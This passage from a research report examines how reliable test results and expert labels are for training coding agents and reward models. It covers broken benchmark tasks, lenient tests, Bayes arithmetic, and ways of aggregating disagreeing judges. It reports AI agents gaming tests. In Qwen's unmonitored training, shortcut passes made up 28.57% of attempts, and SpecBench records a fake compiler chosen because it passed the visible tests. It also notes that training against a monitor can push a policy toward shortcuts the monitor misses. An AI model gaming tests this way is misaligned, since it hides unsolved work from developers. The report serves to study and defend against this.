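OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built by the company Scale AI, and later audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents examined each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. Both percentages assume that the 445 unflagged tasks are sound. The Decoder's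 *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task whose instructions specify a single space but whose hidden test requires two. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in a July 8, 2026 post, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

An unfair test that fails every attempt teaches a reinforcement learning policy nothing, because every attempt gets the same reward. A reward model trained on the same attempts is worse off, because its training data labels correct patches as wrong. This is a reason to drop every task that no agent has solved, as SWE-RM does. *The Verification Horizon*, from the Qwen Team, reports that badly specified tasks made up a much larger share of the tasks its model never solved than of those it solved often.

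### Tests that accept wrong work

Audits that start from failures tend to miss lenient tests, because a task on which wrong patches pass looks like a success. In OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro, for 9.4% of tasks the problem engineers chose most often was low test coverage, while the agent-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. The blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* instead checked 100 random tasks, with help from Claude, and found many whose tests barely touched the required behaviour. One test, from the flipt project, required the wrong behaviour. The developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" work like "is one of" and wrote tests with the same mistake, so an agent fails if it follows the description and passes if it repeats the bug.

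Researchers have estimated how many accepted patches are wrong by testing them again, more thoroughly. The study that uncovered CodeStory's faulty patch, whose counts Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) review in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, covered 877 patches from three systems, all of which had passed on SWE-bench Verified. Running all of each project's tests, rather than the benchmark's selection, exposed 68 wrong patches, or 7.8%. Running each patch and the developers' fix on the same generated inputs showed that 260 patches behaved differently from the fix, though a difference is not necessarily an error. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They could not decide about the other 51, usually because nothing specified what the program should do with the generated input.

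Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, went further and wrote new tests to catch wrong patches. They first had GPT-5 write tests for code around the fix that the existing tests never ran. Then they had it write deliberately faulty patches that still passed, and more tests to catch those. In one Django task, the program has to hand a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can only hold text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. The original test only uses passwords that are already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

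The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches from the leading 30 agents that had passed the original tests. The top agent's resolve rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Stronger tests can also reject correct programs. Yu and colleagues inspected their tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks had some tests tied to the developers' particular fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8% figure. Excluding those tasks gives 1,683 rejections, or 15%. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar problem with MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected, but on inspection only about half of those accepted programs were wrong. A reasonable estimate for SWE-bench Verified is that between 8% and 20% of the passing patches from agents of that period were wrong.

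These errors are systematic. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches and found faulty logic in 47 and incomplete fixes in 35. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes another Django task, where the developers' tests check the output of `escape()` but never run `urlize()`, which the fix also has to change, so a patch that corrects only the visible symptom passes. A reward model trained on many such labels would learn to reward patches that fix only the symptom, the same mistake that hurried reviewers made in the SymPy example.

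### What tests leave out

A patch can do everything the issue asks and still be unacceptable to any maintainer. In early 2026, researchers asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, to review 296 AI-written patches as they would any pull request. The maintainers did not know which patches were AI-written.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. The researchers therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so that an agent with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Before this correction, the agents' test scores were 35 percentage points higher than their scores from the maintainers. After it, they were still about 24 points higher, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the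 patches that passed the tests.

Only part of this gap comes from qualities that tests cannot measure. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as verbose code or disregard for the project's conventions. They rejected others because the patch broke something else or failed to fix the reported problem, and in those cases the passing test result was an ordinary false positive. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches accepted barely rose, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now had only quality problems.

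The researchers caution against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would revise the patch after review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects and worked without the automated checks that normally accompany a pull request. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The correction also assumes that the factors that led maintainers to reject human fixes affected AI patches in the same proportion.

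The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests and found valid ones on only one of 27 tasks. Unfair tests may therefore be rare outside the difficult tasks that OpenAI audited, although the 31 patches were not a random sample.

When a patch works but is hard to read, a passing test label is correct if it is meant to record whether the patch fixes the bug, but wrong if it is meant to record whether the patch is good. This error is systematic because the tests don't measure readability. A policy trained only on test results therefore has no incentive to write readable code.

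### What a pass is worth

A label's reliability depends on how often the policy is right as well as on the tests. Suppose that 30% of an agent's attempts are correct, and that the tests pass 80% of correct attempts and 15% of incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 300 are correct and 240 of those pass. Of the 700 incorrect ones, 105 pass. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a passing attempt is correct:

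P(correct | pass) = (0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.15) = 0.24 / 0.345 ≈ 0.70

Only 15% of the incorrect attempts pass the tests, but 30% of the positive labels are still wrong. Negative labels are more reliable, because only 60 of the 655 failing attempts (9%) are correct.

With the same tests and a harder set of tasks, where 10% of all attempts are correct, only 37% of the attempts that pass are correct. On tasks where 60% of all attempts are correct, that share rises to 89%. Positive labels are therefore least reliable on hard tasks, where developers need them most. This matters particularly for rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the policy only on attempts that pass.

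The same arithmetic shows that a test can pass a large share of wrong patches even when few of the patches it passes are wrong. Yu and colleagues' top agent passed the original tests on 78.8% of tasks and the stronger ones on 62.2%. If the stronger tests are right, 37.8% of its patches were wrong, and the original tests accepted 44% of those (16.6 of the 37.8 percentage points). The agent's mistakes were presumably subtle ones, which are the hardest for tests to catch.

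In reinforcement learning, the difference between the two pass rates matters most. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed training that uses the group advantages described earlier. They found that

average advantage of correct attempts − average advantage of incorrect ones = (TPR − FPR) / σ

where TPR is the share of correct attempts that pass, FPR is the share of incorrect attempts that pass, and σ is the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. In the example, TPR − FPR is 0.65 and σ is 0.475, so the gap is 1.37. Perfect tests would give 2.18. The policy still moves towards correct attempts, with a signal about 63% as strong. If the difference were zero it would learn nothing, and if it were negative it would get worse. Rad and colleagues saw this pattern when they corrupted the rewards of a small model learning to write Python. Their theory also predicts that,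 as long as the difference is positive, noise changes the speed of learning and not where it ends.

That prediction is a little too optimistic. Gupta and Joshi point out that in the same experiments, with the difference held at 0.3, the model ended at 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. With clean rewards, it ended at 20.8.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also found that training can tolerate considerable noise. They trained models on MBPP and, with probability p, inverted every test result for a group of attempts. Inverting a group's rewards reverses its advantages, so the average signal shrinks to 1 − 2p times its clean strength, as with the random errors described earlier. At noise rates from 5% to 20%, average results stayed within one percentage point of clean training, though the uncertainty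 allows for larger losses, such as 4.3 points at the 5% rate. Corrupting attempts individually appeared to do more harm.

Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their title overstates what this setup can support. They drew new noise each time a problem came up, so a wrong program that passed once would probably fail the next time, whereas a real test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. When they replaced the tests with a language model that predicted the results, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model and to 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each result came from a single run, and the two models differed in how often they erred as well as in the kind of error.

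### What optimisation adds

The 15% in the Bayes example is the pass rate of the wrong patches that the agent writes now. Training makes whatever passes more common, including wrong patches. If the agent learns to write wrong patches that pass 60% of the time, and still gets 30% of its attempts right, the chance that a passing patch is correct falls from 70% to 36%. At 80%, correct and incorrect patches pass equally often, so a pass gives no information about whether a patch is correct.

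Such a shift can happen quickly. In one of the arithmetic experiments described earlier, Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50 of training, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave. The checker had not changed, but the model had learned to produce the kind of wrong answer it accepted.

Not every fault grows like this. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how much extra reward an output earns when it has the feature that fools the checker, and how often the model initially produces that feature. A fault that the model rarely triggers, or that is rewarded only some of the time, may never become common. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of MBPP's lenient tests in which training reward was inflated by about 8 points while accuracy on stricter tests hardly changed. The false positives did not become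 more common over 800 steps.

A model can optimise its output against a test before any training. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks in which two language models revised their patches in response to automatically generated tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, revision raised the number of patches that passed those tests from 229 to 251, but the number of passing patches that failed the benchmark's own hidden tests also rose, from 50 to 64. Of the net gain of 22 passes, 14 were wrong and 8 were correct. GPT-4o also had a net gain of 22, of which 13 were wrong and 9 were correct.

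In the extreme case, called reward hacking, a policy gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The Qwen Team distinguishes reward hacking, where the agent actively takes a shortcut to a pass, from ordinary false positives, which come from gaps in the tests. The team built a separate defence against each.

The team uses an AI agent to check tasks for faulty tests before training. The agent explores the repository, runs commands and reads the tests, then decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. The team compared its verdicts with those of human annotators, measuring precision (the share of the agent's positive verdicts that the annotators agreed with) and recall (the share of the annotators' positive verdicts that the agent also gave). The version that was best at judging whether tests match the instructions had 76% precision and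 87% recall on that question, and 100% precision and 83% recall on clarity. It took a majority vote of three runs and could see worked examples and the developers' fix.

The second question is harder because the judge has to work out what the tests check, and about one in four of its positive verdicts was wrong. Training on the tasks the filter approved still improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro, but it made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

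Filtering tasks can't stop an agent from taking a shortcut on a sound one. For this, the team monitors the agent's whole trajectory during training and lowers the reward when it finds a known type of shortcut. After each stretch of training, another AI agent reviews a sample of trajectories for new shortcuts and adds them to the list. The team compared policies trained with and without the monitor, averaging over three benchmarks:

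| Share of attempts (%) | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut detected | 40.22 | 60.53 |
| Passed the tests using a detected shortcut | 28.57 | 0.56 |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79 | 61.09 |

The total pass rate, which is the sum of the other two rows, was higher without the monitor, so a developer looking only at test results would have chosen the policy that solved far fewer tasks honestly. Late in the unmonitored run, honest solutions fell sharply while the pass rate stayed high.

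The 0.56% figure calls for some caution because it comes from the same monitor that was used in training. A shortcut missing from the monitor's list would count as an honest solution, and training a policy to avoid detection can push it toward such shortcuts. The rise from 40% to 61% in passes with no detected shortcut is encouraging, but it doesn't rule this out.

### When every visible test passes

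*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) keeps some tests hidden from the agent instead of depending on a monitor. Its 30 programming tasks range from a small data-format parser to an operating system kernel. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. A hidden set checks the same features in combination and adds no new requirements. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test does all three in one query. The benchmark measures the gap between the two sets, which is the visible pass rate minus the hidden one. A program that meets the specification would have a gap of zero.

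Every model scored nearly full marks on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores was larger for weaker models, though even the strongest had one. The gap also grew with program size. The largest was 21 points among tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points among those with more than 25,000. At the 90th percentile, the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, though size was only a rough predictor (R² = 0.21).

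Zhao and colleagues call this the reward hacking gap, but they use "reward hacking" broadly, since they rarely found deliberate exploits in the programs they inspected. More often, the agent had built each feature separately and never connected them. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, a result that a weak but honest programmer could also produce. The database would get a perfect score on the visible tests whether or not the agent meant to exploit them, so the motive doesn't affect the label.

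In one of the deliberate cases, the agent had to write a compiler. Its search produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, and a fake that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the candidate with the best visible score, so it chose the fake. Best-of-n selection would also choose the fake if its reward model had learned to predict those visible tests.

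Neither more search nor more tests reliably closed the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task, it grew by 25 points as the agent struggled to meet conflicting demands on tightly connected code. On several other tasks it barely changed, which suggests that the agents could not make the features work together even when the tests required it.

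## How often do experts disagree about technical work, and why?

Experts can catch much of what tests miss. A developer can read SymPy's code and see that CodeStory's patch only suppresses the check, and a maintainer can turn down a working patch that would be hard to maintain. But experts often disagree about the same patch. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues review, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers judging each one. All five agreed on 118 of them (62.4%).

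Unanimous agreement on 62% of the patches is compatible with high individual accuracy. If each of the five developers independently gave the right answer 91% of the time, all five would be right on 0.91⁵, or 62%, of the patches. Two developers with the same accuracy would agree on 84%. Agreement figures need careful interpretation because they depend on the number of judges, the number of possible labels and how often the judges use each label.

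### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two judges give the same label. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DiagEval*, measured it for two test engineers who checked whether AI-generated web applications met their stated requirements. Each engineer independently recorded a pass or a fail for 662 cases:

| | Second engineer: fail | Second engineer: pass |
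|---|---|---|
| First engineer: fail | 91 | 24 |
| First engineer: pass | 27 | 520 |

The two engineers agreed on 611 of 662 cases (520 passes and 91 fails), a raw agreement of 0.923. But the first engineer passed 82.63% of cases and the second passed 82.18%, so they would often agree by chance. If their verdicts were independent, both would pass a case with probability 0.8263 × 0.8218 = 0.679 and both would fail it with probability 0.1737 × 0.1782 = 0.031, for a total chance agreement of 0.710.

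Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the judges filled:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.923 − 0.710) / (1 − 0.710) = 0.734

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Krippendorff's alpha, which several studies below use, is interpreted similarly and works for any number of judges.

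Kappa falls when one label dominates. If each engineer had passed 95% of the cases and they had still agreed on 92.3%, chance agreement would be 0.905 and kappa only 0.19. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, some kappas between AI judges and human annotators were below zero for this reason. Violations were so rare that a few disagreements about them outweighed near-constant agreement about everything else.

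A low kappa of this kind is still a concern, because the rare label may be the one that matters. Of the 142 cases that at least one DiagEval engineer failed, both failed only 91, or 64%. A reward model that has to recognise broken software would learn from labels much less reliable than one would expect from the 92% overall agreement.

### From whether it works to whether it is good

Agreement tends to be lower on whether a program's behavior is desirable than on what the program does. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), raters judged whether 115 patches were valid. They were unanimous on 81 (70.4%), with an alpha of 0.60. They disagreed about whether the code worked correctly for only two patches.

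*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) reports how often pairs of raters agreed on two questions about the same patches, which came from two tools that repair security flaws. They agreed 81% of the time for the first tool and 86% for the second on whether a patch fixed the root cause or only a symptom. They agreed 84% and 74% of the time on whether it also made unrelated changes. The 74% probably reflects real uncertainty about where a defect ends and unrelated code begins.

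Code review depends even more on judgement. For *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), three expert developers labelled 60 comments that an AI reviewer had written on pull requests that each contained a known bug. They labelled a comment "Bug Hit" if it identified that bug, "Valid Suggestion" if it suggested some other worthwhile change, and "Noise" if it was wrong or useless. Raw agreement between two developers ranged from 48% to 75%, depending on the pair. If every developer had used the three labels equally often, chance agreement would be 33%, and kappa would range from about 0.22 to 0.63.

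The same benchmark suggests that judges disagree more about whether a review comment is useful than about whether it identifies a known bug. Pereira and colleagues had three language models judge all the comments from a reviewer built on GPT-5-mini. Depending on the judge, the reviewer had found between 28% and 37% of the known bugs, but one judge rated 42% of its comments useful and another 98%. Whether a comment deserves a developer's time depends on what one thinks code review is for, while matching it to a particular bug is close to a question of fact.

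For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) collected 2,944 pairs of Python snippets. Both snippets in a pair correctly solve the same problem, but they differ in commenting, modularity (how far the code is split into small functions), computational complexity or readability. Three of the study's 73 engineers rated each pair by which snippet they would choose in their daily work, from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B), with no neutral option. For two programs that generate Fibonacci numbers, one engineer gave the strongest possible rating in favor of the heavily commented version, while the other two preferred the sparsely commented one.

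Mokhova and colleagues deliberately report no kappa, because they don't think these questions have a correct answer. Instead they report the average gap between two engineers' ratings of the same pair:

| Difference between the snippets | Average gap (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|
| Commenting | 1.93 |
| Modularity | 1.81 |
| Complexity | 1.67 |
| Readability | 1.49 |
| All pairs | 1.74 |

Two people who chose among the six ratings at random would differ by 1.94 on average, so one engineer's rating for commenting seems to barely help predict another's. The comparison is rough, because the random gap would be different if the engineers used some ratings more than others.

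The results are in the expected order, but the studies used different labels, panels and ways of choosing items, so they can't show how steeply agreement falls. It is also odd that engineers disagreed so much about complexity, since one snippet in each of those pairs is more efficient by a standard mathematical measure and the engineers were told which.

### Slips and missing context

Experts can disagree because one of them made a careless mistake, because both are missing the same piece of context, because the task is ambiguous, or because their professional standards differ. The cause matters because reviewing the work again fixes a careless mistake but doesn't resolve a difference in standards.

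A slip is a mistake that the expert would correct on a second look, such as overlooking a menu or misreading a line. To detect slips, a developer can give the same expert the same item some weeks later, or show the expert the evidence and see whether the verdict changes. Slips should also be about as likely to make a verdict too strict as too lenient. The DiagEval disagreements fit this pattern, since the first engineer was stricter in 24 cases and the second in 27. Hong and colleagues had the cases where the engineers disagreed run again before settling the labels.

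Rerunning helps because a failed attempt rules out only the route the tester tried, and a later success by another route shows that the feature can work. Hong and colleagues make this point about AI agents that test software, but it applies to people too. If all 51 disagreements were independent mistakes, each engineer would have been wrong roughly 4% of the time.

Measuring agreement can't reveal the mistakes that experts share. Wu and colleagues report that automatically generated tests exposed wrong labels on several patches that people had accepted. In the SymPy example, hurried reviewers might all choose CodeStory's patch and so agree perfectly on a wrong label.

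Experts make different assumptions when a task leaves out context. In one pair of sorting programs from Mokhova and colleagues, one program used bubble sort, which is simple but slow on long lists, and the other used merge sort. The task didn't say how long the lists would be. Two engineers preferred bubble sort, while the third slightly preferred merge sort, explaining that it was better suited to larger datasets. Mokhova and colleagues also examined 20 complexity pairs on which GPT-5 and at least one engineer disagreed. Some judges had assumed typical inputs and others the worst case, which explains part of the surprising disagreement about complexity.

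One missing fact can change how a developer judges a review comment, as an example from CR-Bench-v2 shows. The AI reviewer warned that if Django still supported versions of Python older than 2.7, some new code would crash on them. The comment is labeled "Noise", but a developer who believed that Django still supported those versions could reasonably have called it a valid suggestion. Looking up the supported versions would settle the disagreement.

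Missing context can be identified as the cause of a disagreement when the experts' reasons contain an "if" and the disagreement disappears once someone supplies the missing fact. Labelling projects make such disagreements more likely when they show experts a snippet without the surrounding code. Even the 35 professional developers in the patch experiment had to infer what the code they judged was supposed to do, because they did not maintain it.

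### Ambiguous tasks

Experts with identical information may still be answering different questions. Mokhova and colleagues chose one pair for its difference in computational efficiency, but an engineer explained a preference between the two by the quality of the comments. That is a legitimate answer to "which would you choose?" but not to "which is more efficient?". If an ambiguous question causes the disagreement, better instructions should raise agreement even though the experts learn nothing new about the items.

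*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a benchmark for reward models that judge answers about images. Three experts judged each example, and the instructions were rewritten after several pilot rounds. Some annotators had marked answers down over details that the image left open, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The new instructions told annotators to look for major errors and omissions, which excluded disputes like the one about the liquid. Omissions included answers that contain no false statement but are still inadequate, such as describing a picture only as "a photo of a person" or solving a mathematics problem with gaps in the logic.

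All the experts agreed on 75% of correctness judgements, up from 61%, and agreement on which of two answers was better rose from 63% to 75%. Yasunaga and colleagues compared pilot rounds rather than running a controlled experiment, so other changes may have contributed. Some of the agreement also comes from the instruction narrowing the question. Experts who ignore minor faults will agree more often, but a reward model trained on their labels won't learn to detect them. In code review, the same instruction could end arguments about variable names but also hide a gradual decline in readability.

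Agreement rose more in an experiment on political texts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), three doctoral students with a background in political science classified 100 texts by whether each discussed an adversary's domestic politics, and their alpha was about 0.27. They then wrote clearer definitions, listed what to include and exclude, and explained how to treat mixed cases. When they classified the same texts again, alpha rose to 0.64.

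The coders were the researchers themselves, who had seen the texts before and helped write the new rules, so familiarity may explain part of the gain. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because most of the recent language models they tested also agreed more with the coders under the new rules, and those models had no memory of the first round. Two weaker models did worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder for them to follow.

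### Different professional standards

Sometimes experts have the same evidence and understand the question the same way, but disagree about what counts as good work. Each expert then applies a consistent rule and can explain it, and their judgments differ consistently in one direction. The clearest documented case is in mental health.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and self-harm. The psychiatrists first practised and discussed their ratings in a 90-minute session, then scored eight qualities from 1 to 5 using detailed written descriptions of each score. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation (roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses), ranged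 from 0.087 to 0.295. By convention, anything below 0.40 is poor.

The lowest figure was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly the AI stated its limits. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave a score of 2 to 332 of the 360 responses. Expert A gave 170 responses a 4, and Expert C gave 163 of those a 2. The interviews suggest that this gap came from different standards, not carelessness by Expert C. Expert C gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and hardly any did. Expert A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

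Both rules are defensible, and more practice would not bring the psychiatrists into agreement unless one gave way. Jafari and colleagues are therefore sceptical of settling such cases by discussion, which can produce conformity instead of a better label. Ratings differed most for responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where a bad response could do the most damage, and least for those about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

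Missing context also caused disagreement in this study, alongside differing standards. Another of the psychiatrists said that raters have to imagine the person receiving the response and may imagine different people. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study can't measure slips. It included only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it shows that clashes over standards happen but not how common they are.

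Engineering should suffer less from this problem. Finding an input on which a patch fails settles most arguments about whether it works, whereas one of the psychiatrists said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Software projects also have maintainers and written conventions, so engineers who disagree about how many comments good code needs can still agree on how many a particular project expects. The engineers whom Mokhova and colleagues surveyed said that such choices depend on company and project requirements. Telling engineers which project the code is for can therefore resolve some disagreements about standards.

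Conventions rarely specify how much risk a fix may carry, how far it should go beyond the reported bug, or which review comments are worth making. The maintainers described earlier accepted only 68% of human-written fixes that their own projects had merged, which suggests that standards vary even within a project. But the maintainers may have lacked context that the original reviewers had. None of these software studies followed individual engineers closely enough to separate these two explanations, so the share of disagreements that comes from differing standards is unknown.

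### Predicting which items divide experts

A developer can partly predict where experts will disagree by first checking where several language models disagree. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models classify texts from two political-science studies, one on climate security and the other on fiscal policy. From each study, they gave specialists in those subjects with doctorates the ten texts on which the models disagreed least and the ten on which the models disagreed most. Pairs of specialists agreed 93% of the time on the texts with the least model disagreement and 60% of the time on those with the most. Each question had two possible answers, so two people guessing at random would agree about half the time.

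The evidence is thin, with only five specialists and 20 texts in each group. The texts also came from the two extremes, so the contrast would be weaker in an ordinary sample. But a similar pattern appears in software. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge*, an AI judge wrongly accepted 22 patches. Fourteen of them (64%) were patches that had divided the human raters, though such patches made up only 30% of the total.

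Disagreement between models can therefore show where a single expert's label is least reliable and where to look for missing context or unclear instructions. It can't show which of the four causes is responsible, and it doesn't flag items on which all the models make the same mistake. If every model preferred CodeStory's patch because it removed the error message, SymPy's bug would look like an easy case that needed no expert.

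## What can a reward model learn when experts disagree?

Suppose three engineers, Ana, Ben and Carla, compare the two SymPy patches. Ana and Ben prefer the patch by SymPy's developers. Carla prefers CodeStory's because both remove the error and she finds CodeStory's simpler. The reward model's developer has to turn this two-to-one split into a training label without knowing whether Carla overlooked the hidden fault or just cares more about simplicity.

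### Majority vote

A majority vote records the developers' patch as the winner and discards Carla's vote. Majority voting works best when the engineers' mistakes are independent. If each engineer is then right on 80% of pairs, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%.

That average combines unanimous and split votes, which differ greatly in accuracy. A unanimous verdict is right 98.5% of the time. A two-to-one verdict is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single engineer's, because Carla's vote cancels Ana's and leaves only Ben's. Training on majority labels gives pairs with unanimous votes and pairs with split votes the same weight.

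If the engineers always make the same mistakes, voting doesn't help, and the majority is right 80% of the time. If they share only some mistakes, unanimous verdicts lose the most accuracy. For example, if each engineer is still right on 80% of pairs, but one pair in ten has a hidden fault that all three miss, the majority is right on 86.9% of pairs. Unanimous verdicts are then right only 86% of the time, slightly less often than split ones (89%), because when all three engineers miss a fault, they agree on the wrong answer.

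Language models that act as judges share many mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If their mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli summarises the loss with a formula from survey statistics:

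effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their mistakes. With a correlation of 0.391, a panel of nine judges provides as much information as 2.18 independent judges. Three engineers with the same correlation would provide as much as 1.68 independent judges.

Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people. Those people were split on many of the items, so some of the "mistakes" may be reasonable minority readings. For human annotators on the same dataset, Kohli reports 5.79 effective votes. Engineers may also share fewer mistakes than models do, but how people judge everyday sentences is poor evidence of how engineers judge code.

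Choosing more accurate judges doesn't make their mistakes independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models from different companies, each of which picked the better answer in 91–93% of pairs. Their mistakes had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Their majority vote was still right on 93.3% of pairs, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven strong and weak models. Accurate judges are still useful, but adding another one provides less evidence than adding an independent judge would.

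### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the split. The reward model trains towards a 0.67 probability that an engineer prefers the developers' patch. If Δ is that patch's lead in score, the loss is

−[0.67 log σ(Δ) + 0.33 log σ(−Δ)]

The loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = 0.67, which means a lead Δ of about 0.69. With a majority label, the loss keeps falling as the lead grows, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. Entering the three votes as separate comparisons has the same effect as the soft label, because their average loss is the same formula. A developer who already collects several votes per pair only has to keep the individual votes instead of reducing them to a majority label.

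Three votes give only a very rough estimate of engineers' opinion. A standard 95% interval for the share who would side with Ana and Ben runs from 9% to 99%. This randomness averages out over thousands of similar pairs, so the reward model can still learn how often engineers disagree about a certain kind of change.

A reward model can't learn why experts disagree, because the label is the same whatever the reason. If Carla misread the code, the target should be close to 1. If a third of engineers would knowingly accept the fault for a simpler patch, 0.67 describes the profession accurately but is a poor guide for any particular project.

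In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) used a related method that keeps the winning label but requires the preferred answer to outscore the other by more when judges agree. The required margin is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split, so it would be 0.33 for Ana, Ben and Carla. Collecting new human votes would have cost too much, so they took ten simulated votes per pair from a language model. They compared the reward model's predictions with people's estimates of how ten users would divide. The correlation rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on questions with several good answers, but barely changed on questions with one correct answer (0.802 to 0.799).

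The test used only 150 pairs of chat answers, and the correlation fell on two of the six datasets. Still, the pattern suggests that vote shares help more with questions such as how much to comment code than with whether a patch works. Simulated votes would probably help even less with hidden faults, because a single model casting all the votes can miss the same fault every time.

### Estimating each judge's reliability

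If Carla has a much better record than Ana and Ben, counting heads is a mistake. The difficulty is measuring anyone's record without an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this for errors in patients' medical records. Their method needs judges who have labelled many of the same items. For pairs of patches, it works as follows:

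1. Guess the better patch in each pair, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each engineer's accuracy by comparing their votes with those guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability that each patch is the better one, giving more weight to the engineers who now look more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose that after several hundred pairs the estimates settle at 70% for Ana and Ben and 95% for Carla. Starting from even odds, each vote multiplies the odds by the chance of that vote if the developers' patch is better, divided by its chance if CodeStory's is better:

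odds for the developers' patch = (0.70 / 0.30) × (0.70 / 0.30) × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.29

That is a probability of 22%, so Carla outvotes the other two, and here she would be wrong. Her 95% accuracy is an average over all her work, and even a very good reviewer can miss a fault in another part of the library.

When engineers label single patches as correct or incorrect, the method estimates separate error rates for the two kinds of patch. If a strict reviewer accepts 60% of correct patches and only 2% of incorrect ones, her acceptance multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by 30, while her rejection multiplies them by about 0.4. A majority vote would give both verdicts equal weight.

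The key assumption is that judges make mistakes independently once the true label is fixed, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains. If Ana and Ben tend to make the same mistakes, they agree often, so the method raises its estimate of their accuracy and lowers its estimate of Carla's. Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting on the panels of language models. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared mistakes.

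The method also assumes that every item has one true label, so it treats a difference in standards as error. It would make Expert C, the psychiatrist with the strict rule about boundaries, look almost uninformative.

Some trusted labels can keep estimates of the judges' error rates from drifting. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined two language models' labels for code comments with Dawid and Skene's method, using 400 human labels to set the starting error rates. Trusted labels are especially useful with only two judges, because a disagreement between them doesn't show which one is wrong.

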